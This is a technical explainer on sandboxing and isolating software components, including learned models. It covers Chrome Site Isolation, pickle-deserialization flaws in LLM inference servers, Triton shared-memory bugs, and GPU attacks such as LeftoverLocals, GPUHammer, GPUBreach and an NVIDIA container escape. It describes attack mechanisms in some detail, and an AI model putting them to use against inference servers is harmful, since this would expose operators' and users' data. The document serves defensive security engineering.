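Google has measured the overhead of giving each website its own process on a very large scale. Chrome used to let pages from different sites share a renderer, the sandboxed process that turns a page's code into what the user sees. An attacker who took over a renderer could read data from any other site in the same process. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome came to limit each renderer to documents from one site. If a news page contains a frame with an advertisement from another site, the frame runs in a separate process.

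A compromised renderer can request another site's cookies or passwords from the main browser process, so separate memory alone is not enough to protect them. The browser process keeps its own record of which site each renderer serves and rejects requests that do not match.

A compromised renderer can still reach everything that belongs to its own site, including pages on the site's other subdomains. It can also get images, video and scripts from other sites, because the web lets pages embed them. Chrome filters out files that are more likely to contain private data, but only when it can confirm their type.

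Reis and colleagues measured the overhead in October 2018 among Chrome users on Windows. The median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but total memory use rose by only 9–13% because each renderer did less work. The median memory per renderer fell from 87.2 MB to 42.3 MB. Chrome also saves memory by letting frames from the same site share a process across tabs.

Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. Chrome hides most of the delay by starting a new renderer while it waits for the network, and by keeping a spare one ready. This helps less when users press the back or forward button, because the page often comes from a local cache, with no network delay to hide the start-up. At the 25th percentile, these pages took 227 milliseconds instead of 177, an increase of 28.3%. Without the spare renderer, the increase would have been 40.7%.

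Overhead was well above average in some cases. One page that needed ten renderers used 89% more memory when loaded with nothing else open. The engineering took five years, and about 350 people contributed changes to some 450,000 lines of code.

Phones have less memory, so Chrome isolates fewer sites on them. Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) announced isolation on Android only for sites where users enter passwords, which increased memory use by about 3–5%. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation* project page, Chrome 92 added sites that use outside login services and sites that request isolation through a particular header. 9to5Google reported that users could also isolate every site through a manual setting, which used more memory. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* gives about 2 GB of memory as the minimum for any site isolation on Android. Sites without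 a dedicated process share one, and an attacker who takes it over can generally reach the data of every site that doesn't require isolation.

These percentages do not apply directly to learned components, because a model needs all its parameters however few users it serves, whereas a renderer that handles fewer pages needs less memory. Suppose, again with assumed values, that ten users each have a process running a 4 GB model with 200 MB of working memory. If every process loads its own copy of the parameters, they use 42 GB in total. If the processes can compute directly from one read-only copy in shared memory, they use 6 GB.

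### Isolation inside one process

Developers can avoid most of the overhead of switching between processes by dividing the memory of a single process. Some Intel and AMD processors support this with memory protection keys. Each page of memory carries one of 16 keys, and a register in the processor determines which keys the running code may use to read or write. The program can change this register without a system call. It does so before calling the image decoder, so that the decoder can use only its own pages, and changes the register back afterwards.

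Gülmez and colleagues found that a call to an empty function took 23 nanoseconds without isolation, 177 with protection keys and 8,671 with a separate process. At 177 nanoseconds each, the 1,000 calls in the earlier example would add about 3.5% to an inference instead of 400%, not counting any copying.

The difference was smaller when the function did substantial work. Decoding PNG images took 2–12% longer with protection keys and 25–75% longer with a separate process. Some of that gap came from the software that packed the data for transfer, and Gülmez and colleagues expect a better packing method to speed up the separate process as well. With large enough inputs, copying data takes longer than switching with either form of isolation.

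The system can also recover from some errors. If the isolated code tries to access memory outside its own area, the program discards that area instead of crashing and returns to the point before the call, where it can reject the input.

Protection keys are weaker than page tables against an attacker who can run code, because any code in the process can change the register that controls the keys. Developers therefore have to search the program for instructions that write to the register, prevent attackers from jumping to the legitimate ones, check any machine code created while the program runs, and filter system calls that could bypass the keys. Checking new machine code is a particular problem for model runtimes that compile a model as they load it.

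Code inside the process also normally shares the process's open files and its rights to make system calls. *Threadbox* (2025) proposes sandboxes for individual threads and functions, so that developers could restrict one part of a program without splitting it into several processes. This can limit a decoder's system calls, but threads share memory, so a compromised decoder could still read the rest of the program's data unless something else protects that data.

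In-process isolation therefore suits code that a program calls very often with little data, especially when the main concern is accidental memory errors. The photo program calls its classifier only once per photo. With the assumed values, protection keys would save about 20 microseconds on a 5-millisecond inference, which is little reason to give up a boundary that the kernel controls.

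## Messages and shared memory between processes

The kernel controls which processes can use the socket between the two halves of the photo program, but not what the main process does with the bytes it receives. A compromised classifier can send any bytes. If some of them trigger a bug in the main process, the attacker gains that process's rights, including access to the account password, without breaking out of the sandbox.

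*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) calls such bugs compartment-interface vulnerabilities. They often appear when developers divide an existing program. A function that used to get its arguments from trusted code now gets them from a possible attacker, and nobody has added the necessary checks. These bugs are examples of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a privileged program into using rights that they lack themselves.

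### One answer from the classifier

Suppose the classifier answers each photo with a message containing a request number (4 bytes), the length of the label (4 bytes), the label itself and a score (4 bytes). The answer "document" with a score of 0.97 takes 20 bytes. The main process receives the bytes, deserializes them, checks the values and uses them. A compromised classifier can cause trouble at each step.

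Most sockets deliver a stream of bytes that doesn't mark where one message ends and the next begins, so the main process relies on the length field to find the end of the label. If that field contains 4,000,000,000 and the main process doesn't check it, the main process reserves 4 GB of memory before any of the label has arrived. If the classifier sends half a message and stops, the main process may wait forever. The main process therefore needs to enforce a maximum length before reserving any memory and limit how long it waits for a complete message.

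Deserialization turns the 20 bytes into two numbers and a piece of text. This code handles untrustworthy input and runs with the main process's privileges, so under Chromium's rule of two it should be written in a memory-safe language. A memory error here would be as serious as one in an image decoder running in the main process.

The main process then checks that the label is on its list, that the score is between 0 and 1, and that it is still waiting for an answer to that request. The score check can go wrong because floating-point numbers include a special value, "not a number", for which every greater-than or less-than comparison is false. A check that rejects scores below 0 or above 1 lets this value through, but one that accepts only scores of at least 0 and at most 1 rejects it.

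A value's safety also depends on how the main process uses it. If the main process creates a folder named after each label, a label that contains a file path could make it write elsewhere on the disk. If the main process uses the request number to look up a photo without checking that the request is still open, a compromised classifier can change the label of a photo it classified last week. OpenSSH's monitor prevents similar problems with its table of valid requests.

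The main process can also leak data in the messages it sends. Suppose it sends each photo with a 256-byte header but fills in only 40 bytes. The other 216 bytes may still contain whatever that memory held before, possibly part of the password. Compilers can cause smaller leaks by leaving unused bytes between fields. Lefeuvre and colleagues therefore recommend setting memory to zero before sharing it.

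### ShadowMQ

Inference servers, the programs that run large language models, often consist of many processes, sometimes spread over several machines. Several of these servers use ZeroMQ, a messaging library, to pass messages between their processes. The `recv_pyobj()` function in ZeroMQ's Python version receives a message and uses pickle to turn it back into a Python object, so developers can send almost any object without defining a message format.

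As with pickle model files, an attacker's command in a pickle message runs during deserialization, before the receiving process can check the message. If the photo program's classifier sent its answers as pickle objects, a compromised classifier could run commands in the main process by sending a single message. The sandbox would not block the message, because the classifier is allowed to use that socket.

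In November 2025, Oligo Security reported that servers in six inference projects read pickle messages from network sockets without checking who had sent them. Oligo, which sells software for detecting attacks that exploit such flaws, called the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Project | Identifier | Response, according to Oligo |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
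| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default, May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a cryptographic check on messages, May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, June 2025 |
| SGLang | None at the time | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

The flaw spread partly because developers copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both projects. Updating a shared library can fix every program that uses it, but fixing an original file doesn't update its copies, so the maintainers of each project have to find and fix the flaw themselves.

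Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. It identified the sockets by the bytes that ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens. Oligo could not tell from those bytes whether a server uses pickle, so the number of vulnerable servers may be much smaller.

The fixes differ in how well they protect against a compromised component. JSON and msgpack messages normally contain only data such as numbers, text and lists, so reading one does not run commands, whoever sent it. TensorRT-LLM checks an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. This stops outsiders, who do not have the key, but an attacker who takes over a legitimate sender can use its key to sign a malicious pickle message. Restricting a socket to the local machine has the same limitation, since a compromised component may already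 be running there.

### Later flaws in SGLang

SGLang's developers have found pickle hard to remove. In March 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published three more pickle flaws in SGLang, which a researcher at Orca Security had found while auditing inference servers. Two involved network messages, one in the part of SGLang that generates images and other media and the other in a system that runs a model's encoder separately. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the media flaw 9.8 out of 10 and lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as affected. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three.

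The remaining flaw was in a script that replays saved crash records, which are also pickle files. A process that can write to the crash record folder could leave a malicious file there, and its command would run when a developer opened it to investigate the crash. Files that one process writes and another reads therefore need the same care as messages on a socket.

Antiproof, which found another flaw, CVE-2026-7301, reports that the affected socket accepts only local connections by default. But every serving example in SGLang's installation guide uses a setting that opens the socket to the network.

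In July 2026, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another socket that read pickle messages from anyone who could connect. No patch was available when CERT/CC published the note. SGLang's maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but the setting that allows pickle between processes was still on by default.

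CERT/CC lists a similar flaw in SGLang, CVE-2026-15976. When SGLang updated a model's parameters, it could fall back to PyTorch's unrestricted pickle loader. Changing the message format would not have fixed this, because the pickle data came from a model file.

### A length that changes after the check

Once the main process has read a message from a socket, the classifier cannot change its copy. Shared memory, which programs use to avoid copying large inputs, lacks this protection. Both processes map the same physical memory, so the classifier can change a value while the main process is using it.

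Suppose the classifier puts its label in shared memory, preceded by the label's length. The main process has a 64-byte buffer for the label and checks the length before copying:

1. The main process reads the length, which is 16.
2. It compares 16 with its limit of 64 and approves the copy.
3. The compromised classifier changes the length to 4,096.
4. The main process reads the length again to find out how much to copy, and copies 4,096 bytes into the 64-byte buffer.

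The last 4,032 bytes overwrite whatever follows the buffer in the main process's memory. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, or a double fetch when the program reads the same value twice.

The two reads may be only nanoseconds apart, but the classifier can run on another processor core and keep switching the length between 16 and 4,096. Suppose each read is equally likely to return either value, independently of the other. Half the time the first read returns 4,096, and the main process rejects the message. A quarter of the time both reads return 16, and nothing happens. In the remaining quarter, the attack succeeds. If the main process ends the classifier after the first rejected message, the attacker still has a one in three chance of succeeding before then.

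The remedy is for the main process to copy the length once into its own memory, check the copy, and use only that copy from then on. If the copied length is 4,096, the check rejects it, and if it is 16, the process copies 16 bytes of text even if the shared field has since changed. The process must also copy the text before checking it, because otherwise the classifier could change an approved label before the process copies it.

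A program can contain a double fetch even if its source code reads the value only once. A C compiler normally assumes that no other process will change the memory, so it may generate a second read. Programmers have to tell the compiler to read a shared value only once.

Copying a length takes almost no time, but copying a large photo cancels much of the benefit of shared memory. The main process can leave the pixels in shared memory if nothing it does depends on their staying the same. In the photo program, however, the main process also uploads the picture, and if it uploads from memory that the classifier can change, a compromised classifier could replace a beach picture with something offensive after classifying it. The main process can prevent this by giving the classifier read-only access to the photo, which the page tables enforce, or by uploading from its own copy.

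### Locks in shared memory

Processes that share memory often use locks to avoid changing the same data at once. The locks usually have to be in shared memory too, where a compromised process can alter them. Lefeuvre and colleagues found such a problem in the web server Nginx, which has a privileged master process and less privileged workers that handle network traffic.

If an Nginx worker crashes while holding a lock, the master releases the lock so that the other workers don't wait forever. A compromised worker could alter the lock and then crash, making the master use a false memory address when it released the lock. The flaw was about ten years old, but its impact was low because the master would overwrite a value only if it matched the worker's process ID. Lefeuvre and colleagues found no existing framework for dividing programs into compartments that protects against altered locks.

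Copying first does not work for a lock, because both processes have to use the same one. In the photo program, the main process could avoid needing a shared lock by giving the classifier one photo at a time and waiting, up to a time limit, for a message on the socket.

### NVIDIA Triton's Python backend

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server is an open-source program for running models from many machine-learning frameworks. Its Python backend runs models written in Python and does some of the work for other kinds of models. According to *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, an August 2025 report by the cloud security company Wiz, the backend's C++ code passes requests to a separate "stub" process, which loads and executes the model's code. The two processes communicate through a named region of shared memory. On Linux, such a region appears in the file system, and a process that knows the name and has the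 right permissions can open it.

According to NVIDIA's *Shared-Memory Extension*, Triton also lets a client register a shared-memory region by name and have Triton read inputs from it or write outputs to it. This can be much faster than sending large inputs and outputs over the network. The security of the backend's own region depended on three assumptions, and Wiz found that all three could fail.

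Anyone who could send the server a request could learn the shared-memory region's name, although the design assumed that outsiders would not. The name contained a long identifier that would be hard to guess, but a very large request could make the backend exceed its shared-memory limit, and the resulting error message included the full name. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23320* records this flaw.

Triton's public interface relied on clients to register only their own shared memory regions. It did not check whether a name belonged to a client's region or to one of Triton's own. A client with the leaked name of the backend's private region could register that region, then read and change its contents through ordinary inference requests. Triton was a confused deputy because it used its own permission to open the region for a client that lacked that permission.

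The shared memory region held a queue of internal messages and data structures with pointers, which are memory addresses that the program follows. An attacker who changed these could make the server access memory outside the region. Wiz concluded that an attacker could use this to run code and take over the server, but did not publish the details of that step.

The attacker Wiz described was a remote client who had not logged in. An attacker who had taken over the model's code in the stub process would have needed neither the leaked name nor the public interface, because that process already had access to the shared memory region.

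NVIDIA does not present the stub process as a defence against malicious models. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* warns that Triton provides no security sandbox for model code, whether it runs in the server's own process or a separate one. Operators are supposed to run only code from trusted sources. Under that policy, the server could reasonably trust what the stub process wrote until clients could write to the same memory.

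### Fixes and later flaws in Triton

Wiz reported the three flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published fixes on 4 August. Operators had to update both the server and the Python backend to version 25.07.

The Python backend's shared memory soon needed another fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025), published in September, describes a flaw that let an attacker find and access the shared region and corrupt memory, which might crash the server. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23329* lists all versions before 25.08 as affected, so servers that had installed the August update were still vulnerable. A notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, includes CVE-2025-23316, a more serious flaw fixed at about the same time. An attacker could run code on the server by manipulating the model name in a request to Triton's model-control interface.

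Two earlier vulnerabilities involved Triton's shared memory. NVD's *CVE-2024-0088 Detail* records improper memory access through the public shared-memory interface. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-0116* describes a flaw that let a user release a region while Triton was still using it, which could make the server read outside the region and possibly crash.

Passing a handle avoids the need to keep the name of a shared memory region secret. On Linux, a process can create a region without a name in the file system and send an open handle to another process through a socket. The kernel interprets handle numbers separately for each process, so an outsider who sees the number in an error message cannot use it to open the region. The public interface could not open the region by name either. The two processes would still need to check everything they read from the region.

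The receiving process also has to control the region's size. If a compromised classifier can shrink a region while the main process is reading it, the main process may try to read memory that no longer exists, and the kernel normally terminates the process. On Linux, the main process can prevent this by creating an unnamed region and permanently fixing its size before sharing it.

### Messages with a fixed format

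The photo program can avoid many of these problems by sending its labels as numbers instead of text. If the classifier has 40 labels, both processes can keep the same numbered list of them, and each answer needs only a request number, a label number and a score. Every message is then 12 bytes long, with no length field to falsify, no text to mistake for a file path and no memory addresses. The main process still has to check that the label number is between 0 and 39, that the score is valid and that the request is open.

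Developers of larger programs usually describe messages in an interface definition, which lists the type of each field. A tool then generates the code that reads and writes the messages, so developers don't have to write a parser for each one. Chromium passes model files to its on-device model process through such an interface. The generated code can reject a message that has text where a number should be. Developers still have to write program-specific checks, such as whether a request is open, and neither kind of check can detect an incorrect label.

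Language models output text, so they need messages of variable length. The main process can still set a maximum length, check that the bytes are valid text and avoid formats that contain instructions. NVIDIA's guide recommends limits on input size, running time and the number of simultaneous requests. It also advises checking any value from a request before using it to open files, contact other servers or decode media, even if the sender has logged in.

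Operators sometimes have to set such limits themselves. One Triton setting controls how many response objects can stay in memory for each queue. It defaults to the largest value it can hold, normally about 2.1 billion. NVIDIA warns operators who let untrusted clients stream responses to choose a lower limit, but too low a limit can slow the server.

### RLBox and unchecked data

In a large program, developers can easily forget a check. In *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) describe isolating image, audio and video libraries in Firefox. They made many mistakes at the boundary and discovered many of the resulting bugs only after building RLBox, a tool to help find them.

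RLBox uses C++ types to mark data that comes from a sandboxed library. A whole number from the library has the type `tainted<int>` instead of the usual `int`. The program can add two tainted numbers or store one, but the result stays tainted. If a developer uses a tainted number to make a decision, the compiler reports an error. To remove the mark, the developer has to write a function that checks the value.

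For values in shared memory, RLBox requires developers to use a function that copies the data into private memory before checking it. If a developer uses the simpler checking function, which is meant for data that is already private, the program does not compile.

When Firefox decodes a JPEG picture, the decoding library keeps the current line number in shared memory. Firefox compares this number with the picture's height, then uses it to calculate where to write the next line of pixels. A compromised library could change the number between those two steps and make Firefox write outside the picture's memory. Narayan and colleagues found that Firefox read and changed many shared values repeatedly in different functions, which made copying each one by hand impractical. RLBox can "freeze" such a value by keeping a private copy and checking that the original has not changed when the program uses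 it.

RLBox also restricts callbacks, which are functions in the main program that the library may call. Developers have to register each callback and can withdraw it when the library no longer needs it. RLBox also stops the main program from giving the library the addresses of the program's own data. In the photo program, the main process could similarly keep its list of open requests private and give the classifier only request numbers.

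Developers can introduce RLBox gradually. They first mark the data while the library still runs without isolation, then fix the compiler errors one at a time, testing the program after each change. One function removes the mark without checking the data. It is useful during the transition and for data such as decoded pixels, where any value is acceptable, but a developer could misuse it to silence an error.

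RLBox works with different kinds of isolation. When the libraries ran in separate processes, pages took 13% longer to load and memory use rose by 18%. With software fault isolation, which keeps the library in the same process but restricts the addresses its compiled code can use, pages took 3% longer and memory use rose by 25%. By the time of the paper, Firefox was using RLBox with a WebAssembly sandbox for a font library.

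RLBox ensures that a check exists, but not that it is correct. A function that accepts label numbers up to 400 when the list has 40 entries would compile without an error. RLBox also depends on C++ types, so it does not help with programs written in C. Lefeuvre and colleagues note that it does not prevent leaks from uncleared memory.

### How common interface flaws are

Lefeuvre and colleagues built ConfFuzz to find out how often interfaces have such flaws. It tests the boundary between two parts of a program by fuzzing, which means running the program many times with altered data and watching for crashes. ConfFuzz alters the values that cross the boundary, such as function arguments, return values and shared data. After each new crash, it tries to find the smallest set of changes that causes the crash.

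They tested 25 applications with 36 interfaces, which gave 39 combinations. In 31 of these, the untrusted part was a component that the application used, as in the photo program. In the other eight, the component was trusted and the rest of the application was not, as when a program isolates the code that holds its encryption keys. ConfFuzz found 629 distinct flaws in 15,371 crashes:

| Possible effect | Untrusted component (379 flaws) | Untrusted application (250 flaws) |
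|---|---|---|
| Invalid memory read | 246 | 154 |
| Invalid memory write | 124 | 60 |
| Execution at an invalid address | 12 | 3 |
| Misuse of the memory allocator | 24 | 78 |
| Use of an empty pointer | 195 | 103 |

The columns add up to more than 629 because about a third of the flaws had several effects. More than 75% of the combinations had at least one flaw that could cause an invalid write. About two thirds of the write flaws let the attacker choose the address, which can be enough to take over a process.

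These figures do not directly measure the risk in a program like the photo program. Lefeuvre and colleagues tested undivided programs at places where developers might divide them, and most of the interfaces were ordinary function calls that pass memory addresses. A 12-byte message contains no addresses, so many of these flaws could not occur in it. The figures are also incomplete, because the tests used less than 10% of the interface's functions in some combinations, and ConfFuzz did not look for double fetches or leaked data.

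Running the parts in separate processes does not remove the flaws if the interface stays the same. ImageMagick, a program for converting images, uses the library libghostscript. Cali, an automatic tool, can move the library into its own process and place the data it needs in shared memory. But the library can still call an ImageMagick function that copies a message, and it supplies the message's address, length and destination. A compromised library could therefore write anywhere in ImageMagick's memory, as often as the attacker wanted.

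### What makes an interface safer

The number of functions in an interface barely correlated with the number of flaws, and the complexity of the data mattered more. The Apache web server's interface for add-on modules has a single function, but ConfFuzz found 71 flaws in it when testing a module that converts Markdown text to web pages. Apache gives each module a data structure with more than 75 fields, mostly pointers to other parts of the server. Placing the boundary around the Markdown library inside the module reduced the number of flaws by a factor of 5.5.

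Interfaces that send data in only one direction did best. ConfFuzz found no flaws in a part of the XML library libxml2 that writes files, though it tested all 47 functions. The application sends data to the library and uses nothing that comes back. A classifier has to return an answer, but the photo program can keep it very simple.

The program should check data as soon as it crosses the boundary. About 42% of the crashes required more than one altered value, often because one value sent the program into its error-handling code, where another caused the crash. Unchecked data can also reach parts of the program that never communicate with the compromised component. For example, a compromised network library could pass a false address and length through the download tool curl to the encryption library and cause a crash there.

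Programs that isolate encryption keys need particular care. Lefeuvre and colleagues tested two ways of isolating the keys in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and could extract a key in both cases. One interface let the caller choose the memory addresses of the text and the key, so the caller could make the library treat the secret key as text. OpenSSH's monitor avoids this because the child process sends only the hash to be signed, and the monitor chooses the key.

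Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend that components exchange file names and open files separately, because it is hard to determine which component should close a shared file object. A sandboxed classifier that cannot open files has to receive a handle instead. When the kernel passes a handle through a socket, the receiving process gets its own handle, so either process can close its handle without closing the other's.

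### Testing the main process

Developers often test a sandbox by attacking the component inside it, but they also need to test the process that receives the component's answers. For the photo program, they could replace the classifier with a test program that sends altered lengths, invalid scores, repeated answers and unfinished messages. They could then run the main process with a memory-error detector, as ConfFuzz does, to catch errors that might not cause a crash.

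Such tests can find bugs that matter even in an undivided program. In sudo, a Linux command that runs programs with administrator rights, ConfFuzz found a memory error about ten years old that users could trigger by entering a password shorter than eight characters.

Tests for double fetches are less reliable, because the shared value has to change between the main process's two reads. A test program can keep changing the value while it repeats the same request thousands of times, but a run without crashes may only mean that the timing was never right. Developers therefore also need to review every place where the main process reads shared memory, or send small values such as lengths and labels through the socket instead.

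## Graphics processors, caches and timing

A classifier that uses a graphics processor (GPU) also communicates with the graphics driver, part of which runs in the kernel. Other programs use the same driver and GPU. Data can leak or change there without crossing the socket between the two halves of the photo program, so the main process can't catch this by checking the classifier's messages.

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. A GPU does thousands of these operations at once, and most large language models would be too slow without one. Sandboxes normally block access to devices because a driver bug can give an attacker control of the kernel, and so the whole computer. Learned components often need a GPU, and therefore an exception to this rule. The photo program's classifier is small enough to run on the main processor, which would avoid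 the exception.

### From the classifier to the graphics chip

Suppose the classifier uses an NVIDIA GPU. A photo then takes this route:

1. The model runtime calls NVIDIA's user library, which runs in the classifier's own process.
2. The library makes system calls to the kernel driver, asking for GPU memory and for work to start.
3. The driver reserves the memory and writes page tables that give the classifier its own range of GPU addresses.
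4. The GPU copies the parameters and the pixels from main memory into its own memory.
5. The GPU runs a series of short programs, often one for each layer of the network, and checks every address against the page tables.
6. The scores travel back to the classifier's memory, and the classifier writes a label to the socket.

Only some of these parts belong to the classifier alone:

| Part | Who uses it |
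|---|---|
| User library | The classifier, in its own process |
| Kernel driver | Every process that uses the GPU |
| GPU page tables | One set per process, all in the same GPU memory |
| GPU memory chips and main cache | Every process that uses the GPU |
| Arithmetic units and their local memory | Processes that take turns or run side by side |
| The GPU's control processor and its firmware | Every process that uses the GPU |

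An attacker who has compromised the classifier also controls its copy of the user library. They can send the driver malformed requests or use valid requests to run their own GPU programs. Running a GPU program normally requires no rights beyond access to the device.

### Data left in local memory

A GPU groups its arithmetic units into compute units, each with its own fast local memory, typically 16 to 64 KB. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that some GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm did not clear this memory between programs, so a GPU program could read data that another process's program had left there.

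The attacker's GPU program can be less than ten lines long. It copies local memory that it has not written to into a place where the attacker can examine it. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each run collected about 5.5 MB, the local memory of all 84 compute units.

Sorensen and Khlaaf read another user's conversation with a language model of 7 billion parameters by collecting 181 MB of leftover data per question from the graphics processor's local memory. The attacker could identify the model by comparing this data with publicly available models. The last layer's parameters were too large to collect from local memory, so the attacker downloaded them with the public model and collected only the layer's input. The attacker could then repeat the layer's calculation and reconstruct the answer with few errors. The attack worked between processes and between containers, but it would not work on a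 model that the attacker could not obtain.

By February 2024, Imagination had released a fix for its affected GPUs and Qualcomm had patched some devices. Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked data. AMD was still considering what to do. NVIDIA and Arm said the flaw did not affect their devices. Researchers had found similar leaks in NVIDIA GPUs years earlier, which may explain why NVIDIA's GPUs no longer had this flaw.

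Until a fix arrived, developers could make their own GPU programs overwrite local memory with zeros before finishing. They also had to stop the compiler from deleting that step, which it may do because nothing reads the zeros afterwards. Most users could not apply the workaround because the GPU programs they run are deep inside libraries. Web pages did not appear able to carry out the attack, because browsers add memory checks to the pages' GPU programs.

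### Flipping bits in another user's model

Clearing memory stops a program from reading old data, but a program can still change data it has no address for. Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Opening one row rapidly and repeatedly drains charge from cells in nearby rows and can flip the bits stored there. This effect is called Rowhammer. The attacker accesses only their own memory, so the GPU's page tables don't block these accesses.

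In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. The memory restores the charge in every row many times a second, so the attacker has to open a row at least 12,300 times before the next refresh. The chips also detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. This defence appeared to track only 16 rows in each bank, a section of a memory chip. Lin and colleagues got past it by opening 17 or more rows in turn, and found eight bits they could flip across four banks.

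Changing one bit can ruin a model if it is a high exponent bit. Many models store each parameter in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the parameter by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a parameter of 0.01 becomes about 655. That value then overwhelms the others in the calculation.

In the experiment, the attacker and the victim took turns on the GPU, with no error correction in its memory. The attacker reserved a large area of memory, found a bit that would flip, and released the piece containing it. The victim's memory allocator immediately reused that piece for a PyTorch model, and the attacker then flipped the bit. This table gives each model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures in 1,000 categories, before and after one such flip:

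| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |
| Average | 71.26% | 0.08% |

Random guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each placing a different parameter at the vulnerable bit. All 50 took about half an hour, but eight attempts were enough to eliminate more than 99% of the average accuracy. Flips that changed only a parameter's digits did almost no harm.

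The photo program could detect such a collapse by regularly classifying a few pictures with known labels. In later work, some of the same researchers used a flipped bit to do more than break a model.

### From GPU memory to the whole computer

GPU page tables are stored in GPU memory, so an attacker can flip bits in them too. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) placed one of the attacker's page tables over a vulnerable bit. After the flip, an entry in that table pointed to another page table, which the attacker could then edit to reach any address in GPU memory.

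With this access they copied encryption keys and language-model parameters from other processes. They also changed a single branch instruction in NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to 0%. Checking the parameters for changes would not reveal this attack, because it does not alter them.

The attack could also reach the main processor. Many computers have an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can use. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of its driver's memory, and the driver used certain values there without checking them. Lin and colleagues changed those values, which made the driver write to the wrong places in kernel memory and gave them full control of the computer even with the IOMMU on. The driver had the same kind of flaw as a main process that uses a compromised classifier's messages without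 checking them, but the driver runs with the kernel's privileges.

Because of this last step, the attack matters even on a single-user computer. If an attacker compromises a sandboxed model process that can run GPU programs on a vulnerable card, they may be able to escape the sandbox through the GPU.

### Error-correcting memory

NVIDIA confirmed the original Rowhammer problem and, according to The Hacker News (2025), urged customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory, and in the GPUHammer tests it slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%. ECC would have stopped both GPUHammer and GPUBreach, but the GPUBreach paper reports that two cloud providers rented out such cards with ECC disabled by default.

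ECC on these cards can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but it can treat three flips as one and "repair" the wrong bit. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims to flip more bits at once. Earlier attacks opened the rows meant to cause flips no more often than the decoy rows used to divert the chip's defence, whereas GPUThor opens them far more often. On an A6000 with ECC off, it produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

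Lin and colleagues then tested the A6000 with ECC on. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it misclassified as a single-bit error. They could not repeat this test on the other three card models they attacked, because they rented those from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on.

A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The attack caused about one such error an hour. Each reset takes roughly 18 minutes, so Lin and colleagues calculate that an attacker could keep a cloud server out of use for about five and a half hours a day.

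Detecting an error did not prevent a takeover either. After ECC detected an error it could not repair, GPU programs kept running for up to 10 milliseconds and could still use a corrupted page table. With the IOMMU off, an attacker needed less than one millisecond to take control of the main system. The error that ECC missed did not stop any programs, so the attacker had as long as they needed and could succeed even with the IOMMU on. In both cases, the attacker first had to spend about four days looking for suitable bits.

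NVIDIA published new advice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which pools computing power for researchers, summarises the advice as using ECC and an IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and reviewing which users share a GPU. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the main system. The advice deals better with the 94 detected errors than with the missed one, although a single missed error in four banks suggests such errors are rare on this card.

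The attack produced no bit flips on the newer cards that Lin and colleagues tried, or on those with other types of memory, including the high-bandwidth memory common in servers. Different access patterns might still cause flips on these cards. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction, or memory that counts how often each row opens and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip. A software update cannot add either to cards already in use.

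### A container escape in three lines

Mistakes in the software that connects containers to a GPU can be much easier to exploit than Rowhammer, which takes skill and preparation. In 2025, a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit let anyone who could run their own container on a shared GPU server take over the whole machine, including other customers' models and data. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* shows that the malicious container could be built with three lines of instructions.

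When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program outside it, with full privileges, to set up access to the driver. The helper started in the container's own folder and inherited environment variables from the container, including one that tells Linux to load an additional library into a program. An attacker could use the helper as a confused deputy by putting a malicious library in the container and setting that variable. The helper would then load the library and run its code with full control of the server. A sandbox that the program inside the container applied to itself would not have prevented this, because the helper ran before that program started.

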